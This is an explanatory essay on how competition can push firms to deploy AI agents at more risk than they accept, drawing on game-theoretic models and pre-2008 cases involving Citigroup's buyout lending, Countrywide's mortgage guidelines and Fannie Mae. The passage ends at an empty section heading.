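# How competition can push companies to deploy AI agents at more risk than they want: lessons from banks before 2008

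## How competition can push a firm past its own risk tolerance

Companies sometimes take up a practice that their own managers consider too risky, because rivals have taken it up and staying out seems worse than joining in. The best-documented examples come from banking before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks lent on ever looser terms, both to home buyers and to companies that private equity firms were buying with borrowed money. Official inquiries later published much of what bankers said and wrote to one another at the time. Companies are now handing work to AI agents under competitive pressure that looks similar from the outside, but whether it is similar depends on what happens inside the firms.

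An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as changing code or moving money, with little step-by-step human direction. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a theoretical study by two Federal Reserve researchers, similarly describes agentic systems as taking consequential actions rather than only making predictions. A person can catch a bad prediction before acting on it, but may not catch an agent's bad payment until the money has gone out.

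A deploying firm is a company that uses an AI system in its own operations or services, whether or not it built the system. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act similarly distinguishes the "deployer", who uses an AI system under its own authority, from the "provider", who develops one and places it on the market. A bank that rents a model from an AI laboratory and lets it handle payments is a deployer. The distinction matters because most of the theory about AI races concerns providers competing to build the most capable system, and a bank automating its back office has less at stake.

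A firm's risk tolerance is the most risk it is willing to bear, as shown by its written limits, its policies or the stated judgement of its leaders. Banks make finer distinctions. *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), guidance from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, defines "risk capacity" as the most risk an institution can take on before it breaches its regulatory, operational and other constraints. "Risk appetite" is the amount and kind of risk it is willing to take within that capacity, and "risk limits" divide the appetite among business lines. The Board avoids the word "tolerance" because writers use it in slightly different ways. A firm can go well past its risk tolerance while staying within its risk capacity. When it does, it breaches none of the constraints that set its capacity, and outsiders may not notice.

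### Copying rivals, and copying their mistakes

Defensive adoption is adopting a practice or technology mainly to avoid falling behind rivals that have adopted it. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) describes a computer simulation in which AI-driven characters play the parts of firms. In one example, an initially cautious mid-sized financial services firm sees that most of the market already uses AI, concludes that "we're falling behind competitors if we wait longer", and adopts it, but pays extra for the vendor with the better safety record. The example illustrates the reasoning but is not evidence that real firms reason this way.

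Herding is broader. It means copying what others do, even against one's own information or judgement. It is also hard to prove. Devenow and Welch (1996), reviewing research on financial markets, pointed out that investors who all buy the same stock may have received the same news. Similarly, if a hundred companies deploy AI agents within six months, they may have copied each other, or the agents may have become good enough for all of them at about the same time.

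Firms herd in adoption when they copy each other's choice to deploy, and in behaviour when their deployed systems make the same decisions. Banks before 2008 herded in behaviour without any AI when they relied on one formula for mortgage risk and misjudged the same securities together. Either kind of herding can happen without the other. Firms may rush to deploy agents because others are doing so, yet buy quite different ones, or they may decide independently and all end up renting the same model.

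Nagaraj and Lee concentrate on how agents behave. When many agents run on one foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which companies build their products), a flaw in that model exposes them all, and adding more agents does not reduce the exposure. Agents may also defer to what other agents are doing, which multiplies the harm from an initial error. If they defer more under stress, their errors can become correlated even without a shared flaw. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration and leave the measurement of real systems as an open problem, so their work shows how such a failure could spread but does not estimate how likely it is. When many firms fail at once because they share an exposure, a method or a supplier, this is called correlated failure.

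### Two firms and an untested agent

In a simple game that illustrates the pressure to deploy early, two firms compete for the same customers, and each has an AI agent it has not finished testing. Each firm must either deploy now or wait for the tests. An untested agent has a 5% chance of a failure costing 60, so the expected loss from deploying it is 0.05 × 60 = 3. If both firms wait, each earns 10. If only one deploys, it takes customers from the other and earns 14 − 3 = 11 after the expected loss, while the other earns 5. If both deploy, neither takes customers from the other, and each earns 10 − 3 = 7.

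| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | Firm 10, rival 10 | Firm 5, rival 11 |
| Firm deploys | Firm 11, rival 5 | Firm 7, rival 7 |

Each firm does better by deploying, whatever it expects its rival to do. It gets 11 instead of 10 if the rival waits, and 7 instead of 5 if the rival deploys. So both deploy and get 7, though each would have got 10 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm has to misjudge anything for this to happen. Both can know the 5% exactly and dislike the outcome in advance.

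Reassurance alone is not enough, because a firm that knows its rival will wait still gains 1 by deploying. An enforced limit works if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. A penalty above 1 for deploying untested agents removes the gain from deploying alone, and a penalty above 2 makes waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. Both firms would gain from such a rule, since it raises each firm's payoff from 7 to 10 and neither is penalized.

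Suppose the lone deployer's payoff is 9 instead of 11, perhaps because customers are slow to switch, and the other payoffs stay the same. Waiting is now the best reply to a rival that waits (10 against 9), and deploying is still the best reply to a rival that deploys (7 against 5), so it is stable for both firms to wait or for both to deploy. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. A firm's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to wait. If it puts that probability at *p*, its expected payoff is 5 + 5*p* from waiting and 7 + 2*p* from deploying, so waiting is better when *p* is above two-thirds. Credible information about rivals may therefore be enough to get both firms to wait in a stag hunt, whereas the prisoner's dilemma requires an enforced limit.

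Credible information is hard to get, however. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI developers who could agree to pace their research, and assumes that rivals see a firm's progress only after a lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a bigger lead before anyone responds, which makes it more tempting to break the agreed pace. Firms that deploy AI face a similar problem. A competitor can see a chatbot on a bank's website, but is unlikely to see how many payments an agent approves inside the bank, or which checks the bank dropped to allow it.

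Some theorists think competition can push firms into much worse outcomes than a few lost points of profit. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence, AI that would match people in all areas. It finds a "suicide region" in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money by doing so. The result depends on the winner taking almost the whole prize and a catastrophe harming everyone, and few companies deploying an agent face either condition. The model's two remedies are more applicable to these companies. One is private liability, which makes failure more costly for the firm that causes it. In the two-firm game, raising the cost of failure from 60 to anything between 80 and 100 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and above 100 waiting is best whatever the other firm does. The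 other remedy is sharing the prize, which reduces the 14 that a firm can earn by deploying alone.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers evidence on whether people behave as these games suggest. It analyses the choices of 338 participants matched in pairs. In each round, a participant chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The maximum setback risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had committed in advance to testing whether higher risk made people more careful and whether people's measured attitudes to risk predicted their choices.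 The results supported neither hypothesis, and participants often chose Unsafe even when the risk could reach 90%.

The rival's last move predicted behaviour much better. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were some 80 to 90% higher in the fullest statistical models. Being behind also seemed to push people towards Unsafe, but this evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies, because the basic effect of race position in those models is statistically significant only if the analysis also accounts for first-round choices. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they studied individuals in a stylised development race, so the experiment is suggestive at most about companies. Still, the rival's choice should make no difference in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, because deploying is best either way, whereas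 people who meet repeatedly seem to match each other's restraint or haste. That leaves some room for reassurance to work.

### Why managers may prefer to fail in company

The games so far treat each firm as a single decision-maker that bears the whole loss, but managers make the real decisions, and they have careers to protect. The economist John Maynard Keynes described this incentive among bankers in *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values* (1931), written weeks after the German banking crisis of that July. A "sound" banker, he wrote, is one who, when ruined, is "ruined in a conventional and orthodox way along with his fellows" and so escapes blame, rather than one who foresees danger and avoids it. Keynes was complaining about bankers who failed to foresee a collapse in prices, but the same incentive applies to bankers who see the danger and go ahead anyway.

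*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models this idea. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest, each with a private hint about whether the investment is good. Able managers get informative hints and the others get noise, but no manager knows which type he or she is. Employers judge ability from the decisions and the results. The model depends on the assumption that able managers all see part of the same truth (Moreno de Barreda, 2011, *Reputational Herding*, lecture slides), so disagreement suggests that at least one manager is incompetent. A second manager who gets an unfavourable hint may therefore still invest after seeing the first one do so. If the investment fails, the two managers share the blame, because able managers could have made the same mistake.

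Scharfstein and Stein claimed that managers herd only if able managers' errors are correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that this holds only for one exact starting belief about the investment. With any other starting belief, a manager who cares about reputation may copy the predecessor even when the two have independent information about the investment.

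Ottaviani and Sørensen also distinguished reputational herding from informational herding, in which people copy others because earlier choices are evidence about what will pay. An owner spending his or her own money could sensibly herd for information. The difference is central to any claim about risk tolerance. A manager who deploys agents after seeing fifty competitors use them without disaster may have honestly concluded that agents are safer than they looked, or may still think them unsafe and want to avoid standing out. Only in the second case has the manager gone past his or her own judgement, but an outsider would see the same behaviour in both.

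Reputation may also reduce herding. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* models decision-makers who herd less when their reputation is strong, because they trust their own information more and can survive a bad outcome. The paper tests the theory on stock analysts by comparing award winners with runners-up of similar ability. If the pattern in the model carries over to companies, those with the strongest reputations should find it easiest to hold back.

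Shared blame makes joint deployment more attractive to the manager in the two-firm game. Suppose the manager's personal loss from a failure falls from 60 to 20 when both firms have deployed. The expected loss is then 0.05 × 20 = 1, so joint deployment is worth 9 to the manager but still only 7 to the firm. In the prisoner's dilemma, the penalty needed to make waiting the manager's best choice whatever the rival does rises from 2 to 4. In the stag hunt, the manager has to be 80% sure that the rival will wait before waiting is the better choice, up from two-thirds.

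Rajan (1994), in *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate*, uses managers' concern for their reputations to explain why banks are slow to retreat from bad lending. As *Portfolio and Financing Adjustments for US Banks* (2017) explains, his theory assumes that a bank can disguise its earnings for a short while, and that investors care more about a manager's ability in normal times than in a recession, when they expect everyone to do badly. If a bank discovers that some of its loans have financed hopeless projects, it can extend them to hide the loss. If it instead stops lending and admits the loss while other banks report profits, investors conclude that its managers are poor. So bad lending continues until a shock hits the whole sector, when banks admit their losses and tighten credit together. Rajan found evidence consistent with this in New England's banking crisis of the early 1990s. Grenadier,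 Malenko and Strebulaev (2013), in *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd*, reach a similar result for projects in general: managers keep "living dead" projects going until a public shock lets them quit with less damage to their reputations. A company with a troublesome AI agent might likewise keep it running until other companies start withdrawing theirs.

Governments can give banks another reason to risk failing together. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) argues that if one bank fails, a healthy one can buy it, but if many fail at once, too few healthy banks remain to buy them. Selling to outsiders who run banks badly then wastes so much value that a rescue is cheaper. Banks anticipate this and make the same kinds of loans so that, if they fail, many fail at once. The regulator would like to promise never to rescue any bank, but nobody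 believes the promise, because a rescue will be the sensible choice once many have failed. Small banks have the strongest incentive to copy others. A big bank profits from surviving and buying up others, so it has reason to lend differently, whereas a small bank can rarely buy a big one and gains more from failing alongside it. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite earlier research in which regional American banks followed 24 large ones into lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84.

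They regard their theory as more specific to banking than the reputational ones, and a government is unlikely to rescue retailers whose agents all misprice their stock. But managers can have a reason to prefer failing together even without the prospect of a rescue. Suppose a manager's loss from a failure falls from 60 to 20 only if the rival's agent fails too. Two unrelated agents rarely fail together, so the manager's expected loss is about 2.9. If both firms use the same agent and it fails for both at once, the expected loss is 1. The manager therefore has a reason to buy from the rival's supplier, and firms that follow each other in adopting agents then end up with agents that behave alike.

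### How to tell that a firm has passed its own tolerance

None of these theories proves that competition caused any particular firm to take too much risk. *Foreseen Risks* offers a rival explanation of bank lending that doesn't require competitive pressure or bias. In its account, banks appear to lend more riskily at some points in the cycle because changing economic conditions alter how much staying in business is worth to them. An economist might add that a firm that chooses to deploy shows by that choice that it tolerates the risk. Both are strong objections to inferring competitive pressure from firms' actions alone. Answering them requires evidence of how much risk a firm considered acceptable before it acted, and three signs provide it.

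The clearest sign that a firm has passed its own risk tolerance is a written limit that it breaks, or raises to fit business it already wants to do. The Financial Stability Board does accept that a business line may need a higher limit, so long as the institution stays within its overall risk appetite, for instance by cutting risk elsewhere or using another line's spare room. It adds that firms may look at market practice but should not set limits strictly by comparison with peers. For an AI agent, good test results would be a sound reason to relax a rule requiring human approval. If nothing has changed except that competitors dropped the rule, a firm that relaxes it has probably moved past its tolerance.

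Leaders may also say in private that the risk is too high while the firm keeps taking it. Private remarks from the time are better evidence than public statements, which leaders write with investors and regulators in mind, and much better than recollections after a disaster, when people often claim to have had doubts. If a risk officer is worried and the chief executive shares the worry but proceeds anyway, that is evidence of pressure on the firm, whereas simply overruling the officer is evidence of disagreement inside it.

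The rarest sign that competition is pushing a firm past its own risk tolerance is the firm asking outsiders to impose a limit, as Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, did in 2007 over lending for company buyouts. Such a request makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma, where each firm would accept a limit on everyone but won't stop alone. Large companies can also have a self-serving motive, since they sometimes favour rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The request is most convincing when the rule would hurt the firm at least as much as it would hurt its rivals.

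A broken limit or a private warning shows that a firm took more risk than it had judged wise, but greed, bonuses or carelessness could also be the cause. Blaming competition requires evidence that rivals influenced the decision, such as a memo that cites their terms, a fear of losing staff or customers to them, or a limit that changed when theirs did.

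## Citigroup and lending for company buyouts, 2007

Leveraged lending means lending to companies that already carry heavy debt, often to pay for a buyout by a private equity firm. The firm puts up part of the price, the company being bought borrows much of the rest, and the lenders rely on that company's future earnings for repayment. Citigroup, then the biggest bank in the United States, was a major leveraged lender in 2007, when its chief executive, Charles Prince, asked officials to restrain such lending.

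### How the terms loosened

Commercial banks had traditionally made these loans. According to the final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, from the 1990s a bank would arrange a package of loans to one company and then sell it on. Other banks took the short-term credit lines, and investors such as funds took the longer loans. Many of the longer loans were securitised, which means they were bundled together and investors were sold claims on the payments. Interest rates were low and investors wanted better returns, so there were many buyers. A bank that expected to sell a loan within months had less reason to insist on strict terms.

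Private equity firms could therefore bargain hard, and banks competing for their business accepted weaker terms. Some loans became "covenant-lite", meaning the borrower did not have to make the usual promises to limit its other debts and keep a minimum amount of cash. Without those promises, a lender has less chance to step in before the company runs out of money. Other loans allowed "payment in kind", which let the borrower cover its interest by issuing more debt. A company that borrowed 100 at 10% on such terms would owe 121 after two years without having paid any cash. Lenders also charged less, and companies refinanced older loans at a smaller margin over the rate at which banks lend to each other.

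In April 2007 the private equity firm KKR announced that it would buy First Data, a card payment processor, in one of the largest of these deals. Its lenders included Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, HSBC, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch. Banks that lent together could see the terms their rivals would accept, so hidden behaviour was probably not the main obstacle to lending more cautiously.

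The arrangement was risky because a bank promised the money when the buyout was agreed, often months before it could sell the loan. Suppose a bank promised $1 billion for a 2% fee, and investors would later pay only 93 cents on the dollar. The bank would lose $70 million on the sale and keep $20 million in fees, for a net loss of $50 million. In the summer of 2007 investors stopped buying, and banks across the industry had to keep loans they had meant to sell.

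### Prince's reasoning

Prince resigned in November 2007. He explained his reasoning on 17 March 2010 in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010). He said private equity firms had pushed the banks until the terms were "quite unfavorable for the banks". The loans were legal, but he doubted whether they were "smart for the lender to do".

He nevertheless thought it "impossible for any individual institution" to announce that it would stop, and he still thought so in 2010. The banks could not agree to stop together either. He said that if he had telephoned his counterparts to propose it, lawyers would have warned him that he would go to jail, because competition law restricts such agreements between rivals. He therefore thought the authorities should consider directing the banks to tighten their terms. The Federal Reserve oversaw the industry directly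 and the Treasury perhaps indirectly, and by his account officials already recognised that the terms had turned against lenders.

The situation Prince described is close to the prisoner's dilemma in the two-firm game. He thought the business unwise and asked outsiders to restrain it, which are both signs of a firm past its own risk tolerance. However, he did not point to any written limit that Citigroup had broken. He was also explaining himself after a disaster, so his account needs support from someone else.

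### The dinner at the New York Fed

Some of that support comes from Henry Paulson, Treasury Secretary in 2007. Timothy Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used to hold dinners where Wall Street's chief executives met senior officials. Prince recalled that almost all the heads of the big banks and securities firms came to one that summer, on 26 June according to Paulson's memoir.

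The Commission's interviewer read Prince the passage. In Paulson's account, Prince had asked whether, given the competitive pressures, regulators might "tamp down some of the riskier practices". Paulson summarized the question as a plea to "order us not to take all these risks". Prince agreed that he had said something like that. He added that they had been discussing lending to private equity firms, whereas the words Paulson attributed to him could cover almost any risk a bank takes.

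The confirmation is not fully independent, because Prince heard Paulson's version first. Still, Paulson had little to gain from inventing a warning that he and other officials had received. When Prince said at the Commission's public hearing in April 2010 that he had asked regulators to intervene, Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent* (2010) called for evidence. Paulson's recollection is the best available evidence for Prince's claim.

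Prince mentioned no response from the officials. In *Citigroup*, a 2014 law review study of the bank, Wilmarth found that the only meaningful constraint regulators had imposed on it before its collapse in late 2008 was apparently a temporary ban on large acquisitions, announced in 2005 and lifted in 2006. The ban had nothing to do with buyout loans, so no order to tighten seems to have followed the dinner. The New York Fed later concluded that faith in self-correcting markets had made supervisors reluctant to press their own views on banks. Regulators didn't issue tighter guidance on buyout lending until 2013.

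Even if officials had promptly ordered banks to tighten standards for new loans, the order would have come too late to make much difference. The market seized up that same summer, and tighter standards would not have released the banks from their existing promises to lend a great deal of money. Officials would have had to act a year or two earlier, and there is no sign that Prince asked them to that early.

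### What "still dancing" referred to

In July 2007, a few weeks after the dinner, Prince told a *Financial Times* reporter in Japan, "As long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance," and added that Citigroup was "still dancing". The line became famous as a summary of the recklessness behind the mortgage crisis.

Prince told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had meant only loans to private equity firms, and that the remark "had nothing to do with the mortgage business". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but other evidence supports his account. A DealBook headline that July, cited by Naked Capitalism, presented the line as the Citigroup chief's view "on Buyouts". The Commission also placed the remark in the part of its report on buyout loans and commercial property, and noted that Citigroup was still expanding its buyout lending that month.

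Prince also complained that people usually left out the start of the quotation, where he warned that things would be "complicated" once the music stopped "in terms of liquidity", meaning once investors' money dried up. In the full quotation, he predicted trouble in a business that he meant to stay in.

Prince may not have seen how much trouble the loans could cause. Supervisors who reviewed Citigroup later in 2007 found that its senior management and risk managers "did not fully appreciate the market risk" of buyout loans it had yet to sell, according to minutes quoted at a hearing of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010). A lender can know that a loan's terms are bad and still underestimate how much it will lose if nobody buys the loan. Prince's testimony is good evidence that he knowingly accepted poor terms, but weaker evidence that he knowingly accepted the losses that followed.

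It is also unclear how large those losses were. The Commission's account of the buyout market gives outstanding commitments for the whole industry, but not Citigroup's own commitments or its eventual losses on them. This limits what the case can prove, since a bank can take on some bad business to keep its clients without endangering itself. But Prince took the loans seriously at the time. On 15 August 2007 he wrote to his board that the credit markets were probably worse than anything the directors had read. He named two problems, leveraged lending and subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit), and discussed leveraged lending first.

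### Why the mortgage losses were different

Citigroup's most damaging losses came from securities that its senior managers thought were nearly riskless. These were the top slices of collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools slices of other securities, in this case mostly ones backed by subprime mortgages, and divides the income from the pool into new slices. Holders of the top, "super senior" slice are paid first, and rating agencies gave it their highest grade.

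By September 2007 Citigroup was exposed to $43 billion of these securities. It had sold $25 billion to separate funding vehicles but promised to buy the vehicles' short-term debt if other investors would not. It had kept the other $18 billion because the yields were too low to attract buyers. It eventually wrote off $30 billion of the total, according to The Independent's *Citigroup bosses under fire for role in credit meltdown*.

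Prince said he did not learn of these positions until that September, and that knowing earlier would not have alarmed him. Tom Maheras, who helped run the investment bank, told colleagues that Citigroup would never lose a penny on them. David Bushnell, the chief risk officer, thought house prices would have to fall 30% nationwide before there was a problem. In June 2007, the month of the dinner, Citigroup told examiners from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that it was leaving the positions out of its published subprime exposure because default was so unlikely. The positions went on to do Citigroup far more harm than the buyout lending that Prince was asking officials to restrain.

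Wilmarth finds the managers' confidence hard to excuse. By 2006, some analysts and investors had worked out that top-rated slices of many CDOs would start to lose money if house prices fell by only 4%. The SEC later alleged that Citigroup's senior management had known of the positions as early as April 2007, though it brought no charges against Prince. But even if the managers should have seen the risk, it doesn't follow that they knowingly accepted it.

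Competition also played a part in this business. Robert Rubin, a former Treasury Secretary and the board's most influential member, urged Prince and the other directors to take more risk to keep up with Goldman Sachs and other rivals. In 2005 the board approved a plan on the basis that Citigroup "needed to take on more risk". The bank rose from fourteenth among CDO underwriters in 2003 to first in 2007. Its rivals' success seems to have made Citigroup willing to take more risk, while its faith in the ratings kept it from seeing how much it was taking. If so, managers were not exceeding a limit they still believed in.

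Some lower-level staff did know that they were accepting loans they distrusted. Richard Bowen, who oversaw reviews of mortgages that Citigroup bought from other lenders, testified that in 2005 the bank decided to "hold our nose" and buy loans with unverified incomes to stay in business. Between January 2006 and June 2007, an outside reviewer, Clayton Holdings, rejected 42% of the subprime mortgages it checked for Citigroup because they failed the bank's written rules on which borrowers and loan terms to accept. Citigroup accepted nearly a third of the rejected loans anyway. Those exceptions are better evidence that Citigroup exceeded its own limits than anything Prince said about CDOs, but Clayton's figures alone do not show that competition was the reason.

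### Whether Citigroup could have stopped

At the hearing on 8 April 2010, Prince explained what he had meant by "impossible". He said that running a securities business was like running a baseball team whose players had no contracts and could join another team any day. If a bank told its bankers to stay out of a business for a year or so, until that business became "more rational", he believed the bank would have nobody left to run it afterwards. He also feared losing market share.

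Bill Thomas, the Commission's Republican vice-chairman, told Prince, "You weren't going to be the lemming that stopped," according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Naked Capitalism quotes. Thomas was right that Prince had a choice, but Prince, unlike a lemming, stood to lose something by stopping. Prince exaggerated when he described that loss as making it impossible to stop.

A made-up example shows how much that cost could matter. Suppose buyout lending earns a bank 4 a year, and a market freeze would cost it 12. If leaving costs nothing, the bank should leave once it puts the chance of a freeze in the coming year above one in three. If leaving means spending 5 later to rebuild the team, the bank should stay until it puts that chance above three in four. Fear of losing staff can therefore keep a bank lending even when it thinks a freeze is more likely than not. In his interview with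 the Commission, Prince gave no figure for the cost of leaving or the risk of staying.

Citigroup could certainly have afforded some restraint, having just reported the best six months in its history. It could have offered key bankers, who lacked such contracts, guaranteed pay to stay through a quiet year. It could also have stayed in the market but taken smaller shares of each deal or turned down the loosest terms. But record profits probably also made restraint harder to defend to shareholders. Prince told the Commission that analysts held the bank to quarterly earnings estimates, and Wilmarth argues that Prince and Rubin depended on trading and investment banking for the growth they kept promising investors.

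Thomas also attacked the two men for keeping their pay after taxpayers put $45 billion into the bank, and said an apology was not enough. Prince replied that he had kept almost all the shares he had acquired over nearly 30 years and had watched them fall from $50 to less than $1. That makes it harder to argue that he went along only because the losses would fall on others. The bankers he was afraid of losing were in a different position because, by his own account, they could leave for a rival whenever they liked.

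## Countrywide and Fannie Mae: matching rivals' mortgage terms

Mortgage lenders worried about losing borrowers to rivals, much as Citigroup's chief executive worried about losing bankers, because someone whom one lender turned down could often get a loan from another. A lender's underwriting guidelines are its written rules on which borrowers and loan terms it will accept. They might require a minimum credit score, a minimum down payment and proof of income. Because the guidelines are a written record of part of the lender's risk tolerance, outsiders can later compare changes in them with what rivals were offering.

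Lenders sold most of the mortgages they made, and the buyers securitised many of them, as banks did with buyout loans. Fannie Mae, a shareholder-owned company chartered by Congress, bought mortgages from lenders and guaranteed payments on securities backed by them. Lenders wanted to sell to Fannie Mae, so its guidelines shaped much of the market. Once Wall Street banks began buying mortgages that Fannie Mae refused, lenders could loosen their terms and still find a buyer.

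### Countrywide's "supermarket"

Countrywide Financial became the biggest mortgage lender in the United States before the market collapsed, and Bank of America bought it in July 2008. In June 2009 the SEC sued three of Countrywide's former executives: chief executive Angelo Mozilo, president and chief operating officer David Sambol, and chief financial officer Eric Sieracki.

The SEC alleged that Countrywide widened its lending guidelines to match any product a competitor offered, which people inside the company called a "supermarket" strategy. If one lender made loans without proof of income and another lent the full price of a house, Countrywide would sell both kinds of loan, even if neither rival offered both. Its guidelines therefore came to include the loosest terms in the market. According to the complaint, they were as wide by the end of 2006 as they had ever been.

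A lender that copies every rival also copies their mistakes. Suppose a lender has ten rivals, and each independently has a 10% chance in a given year of introducing a product that will lose money. If the lender relies on its own judgement, and that judgement is no better than theirs, it also has a 10% chance of offering such a product. If it matches every product its rivals introduce, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The danger grows if the rivals are copying too, because one lender's mistake can then spread to all of them.

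Countrywide's chief risk officer, John McMurray, warned Sambol that outsiders might think the company was letting whichever lender had the most liberal guidelines set its risk standards. His warning is evidence of competitive pressure because he identified rivals' terms as the reason Countrywide's own limits were changing.

Countrywide also made a growing number of loans as exceptions to its guidelines. In a later court filing, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2010), the SEC said that an "exceptions" culture had "started at the top" and that Mozilo had often approved loans "in direct contravention of Countrywide's own credit policies and underwriting guidelines". Competition explains these loans less well than it explains the wider guidelines. If Countrywide had already matched every product on the market, its rivals' published terms probably ruled out these loans too. Some exceptions may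 have been for products that a rival had just launched and Countrywide had not yet added. Others may have been made because Countrywide wanted to lend more.

### Mozilo's private warnings

Some of Mozilo's strongest warnings concerned "pay-option" mortgages, which had adjustable interest rates and let borrowers choose how much to pay each month, even if the payment didn't cover the interest. On a $400,000 loan at 6%, the interest is $2,000 a month, so a borrower who paid $1,300 would add $700 to the debt that month. Countrywide kept many of these loans instead of selling them. In September 2006 Mozilo wrote to colleagues that the company was "flying blind" on how the loans would perform if unemployment rose and house prices fell. According to the SEC, he repeatedly urged Countrywide to sell all of them.

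Earlier that year Mozilo had written that subprime loans covering the whole price of a house were "the most dangerous product in existence." He wanted staff to make no exceptions to the guidelines for these loans.

Countrywide gave investors a more comforting account. In its complaint, the SEC objected to the company's claim that it had "prudently underwritten" its pay-option loans. According to Insure Reinsure's summary of the complaint, the three executives also assured investors that Countrywide lent mainly to borrowers with good credit and had avoided its competitors' excesses. If the SEC was right about the supermarket strategy, the company was copying those excesses. Investors who knew this might have sold their shares, which would have made the strategy more costly for the company. The case for disclosure as a remedy depends on such reactions.

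Time (2009) asked when keeping up with the competition becomes illegal. The SEC accused all three executives of misleading investors about the risks, not merely of lending on loose terms. It also accused Mozilo of insider trading, alleging that he made nearly $140 million by selling shares while he knew things investors did not.

All three denied wrongdoing. Mozilo's lawyer, David Siegel, said Countrywide's underwriting standards and the risks of its loans were "well disclosed to and understood by the marketplace", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC suit accuses Mozilo of fraud*. Sambol's lawyer also cited the company's detailed disclosures and blamed the case on political pressure on the SEC after its well-known enforcement failures. Sieracki's lawyer said his client had defrauded nobody.

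The executives settled in October 2010, days before the trial was due to start. Mozilo agreed to pay a $22.5 million penalty and give up another $45 million in alleged gains, though Countrywide's new owner paid part of the $45 million. He also accepted a lifetime ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company. Sambol and Sieracki agreed to smaller payments. None of the three admitted or denied the allegations, and because they settled, no jury decided whether they had misled investors or whether Mozilo had traded illegally.

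The emails can also be read as showing a chief executive doing his job by spotting a dangerous product and demanding strict controls. That reading would help Mozilo against a charge of fraud. It does less to refute the claim that Countrywide took more risk than he thought wise, because he was describing loans the company was making at the time.

It is harder to say how far Countrywide was acting defensively. It was already the largest lender, and the SEC alleged that it took these risks to "maintain and increase" its market share. Copying every rival to outgrow them is closer to ambition than to defensive adoption, in which a company copies a rival to keep its customers. Mozilo's share sales also complicate the case. Prince kept almost all his Citigroup shares and lost heavily on them, whereas Mozilo sold many of his before Countrywide's collapse. Whether or not those sales were legal, they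 left him with less to lose.

### Fannie Mae's two choices

Sambol told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Fannie Mae would not buy the mortgages Countrywide made under its looser guidelines. Countrywide, Fannie Mae's biggest source of mortgages, began selling a much larger share of its mortgages elsewhere, and other lenders did the same. Fannie Mae issued an estimated 45.0% of new securities backed by single-family mortgages in 2003 but only 23.7% in 2006, according to the written testimony of its former chief executive, Daniel Mudd (2010).

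In June 2005, Thomas Lund, who ran Fannie Mae's single-family business, told fellow senior officers that risk in the market had "accelerated dramatically". Higher-risk mortgages were spreading, borrowers were taking on more debt, and lenders were combining several risky features in one loan. He was also concerned about a housing bubble.

Lund then described "two stark choices". Fannie Mae could "stay the course", which would protect its capital and the quality of its loans but reduce its revenue and market share and weaken ties with its main customers. Or it could "meet the market where the market is", which meant taking on risks it did not know well, at prices that might not cover them, and without the systems to handle the new products. This is a clear written example of managers weighing defensive adoption. Lund thought the risk was rising, and much of his case for taking more of it was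 what Fannie Mae would lose to competitors by holding back.

He recommended studying whether the changes in the market would last, and meanwhile building the capacity to compete in any kind of mortgage. Lund told the Commission that the board agreed to stay the course for the time being. But internal reports showed that by that September the company had begun to buy more of the riskier loans.

Lenders were pushing Fannie Mae to guarantee riskier loans. In July 2005 Citibank executives told Fannie Mae's board that the company was in danger of being marginalized and could not continue on its current course. They proposed that it guarantee subprime loans and "Alt-A" loans, which often required less proof of income than ordinary mortgages. Citibank was the second-largest seller of mortgages to Fannie Mae, so it stood to gain if Fannie Mae took its advice. Over the next two years, Citibank more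 than tripled its sales to Fannie Mae of mortgages on which borrowers at first paid only interest.

Mudd described similar pressure from other customers in his interview with Commission staff, according to the summary in *Memorandum for the Record* (Morain, 2010). He could not recall a conversation with Mozilo that the *New York Times* had reported. But he said lenders commonly told him that Fannie Mae had to buy a broader range of loans to keep their business, and that they had so many other buyers they did not need to state the threat. Countrywide had matched its rivals' terms and now wanted Fannie Mae to compete across the same range of products.

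Mudd denied that Fannie Mae had suddenly changed direction in 2005. He said it had bought small amounts of these loans for years, charging higher fees for them and buying extra insurance. He also said the company had asked whether it was losing business because it was expensive and difficult to deal with or because the business wasn't worth having, and had concluded that both were true. A company could reasonably want to win back business it had lost by being expensive and difficult, but much of the market's growth was in business that wasn't worth having.

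### From caution to expansion

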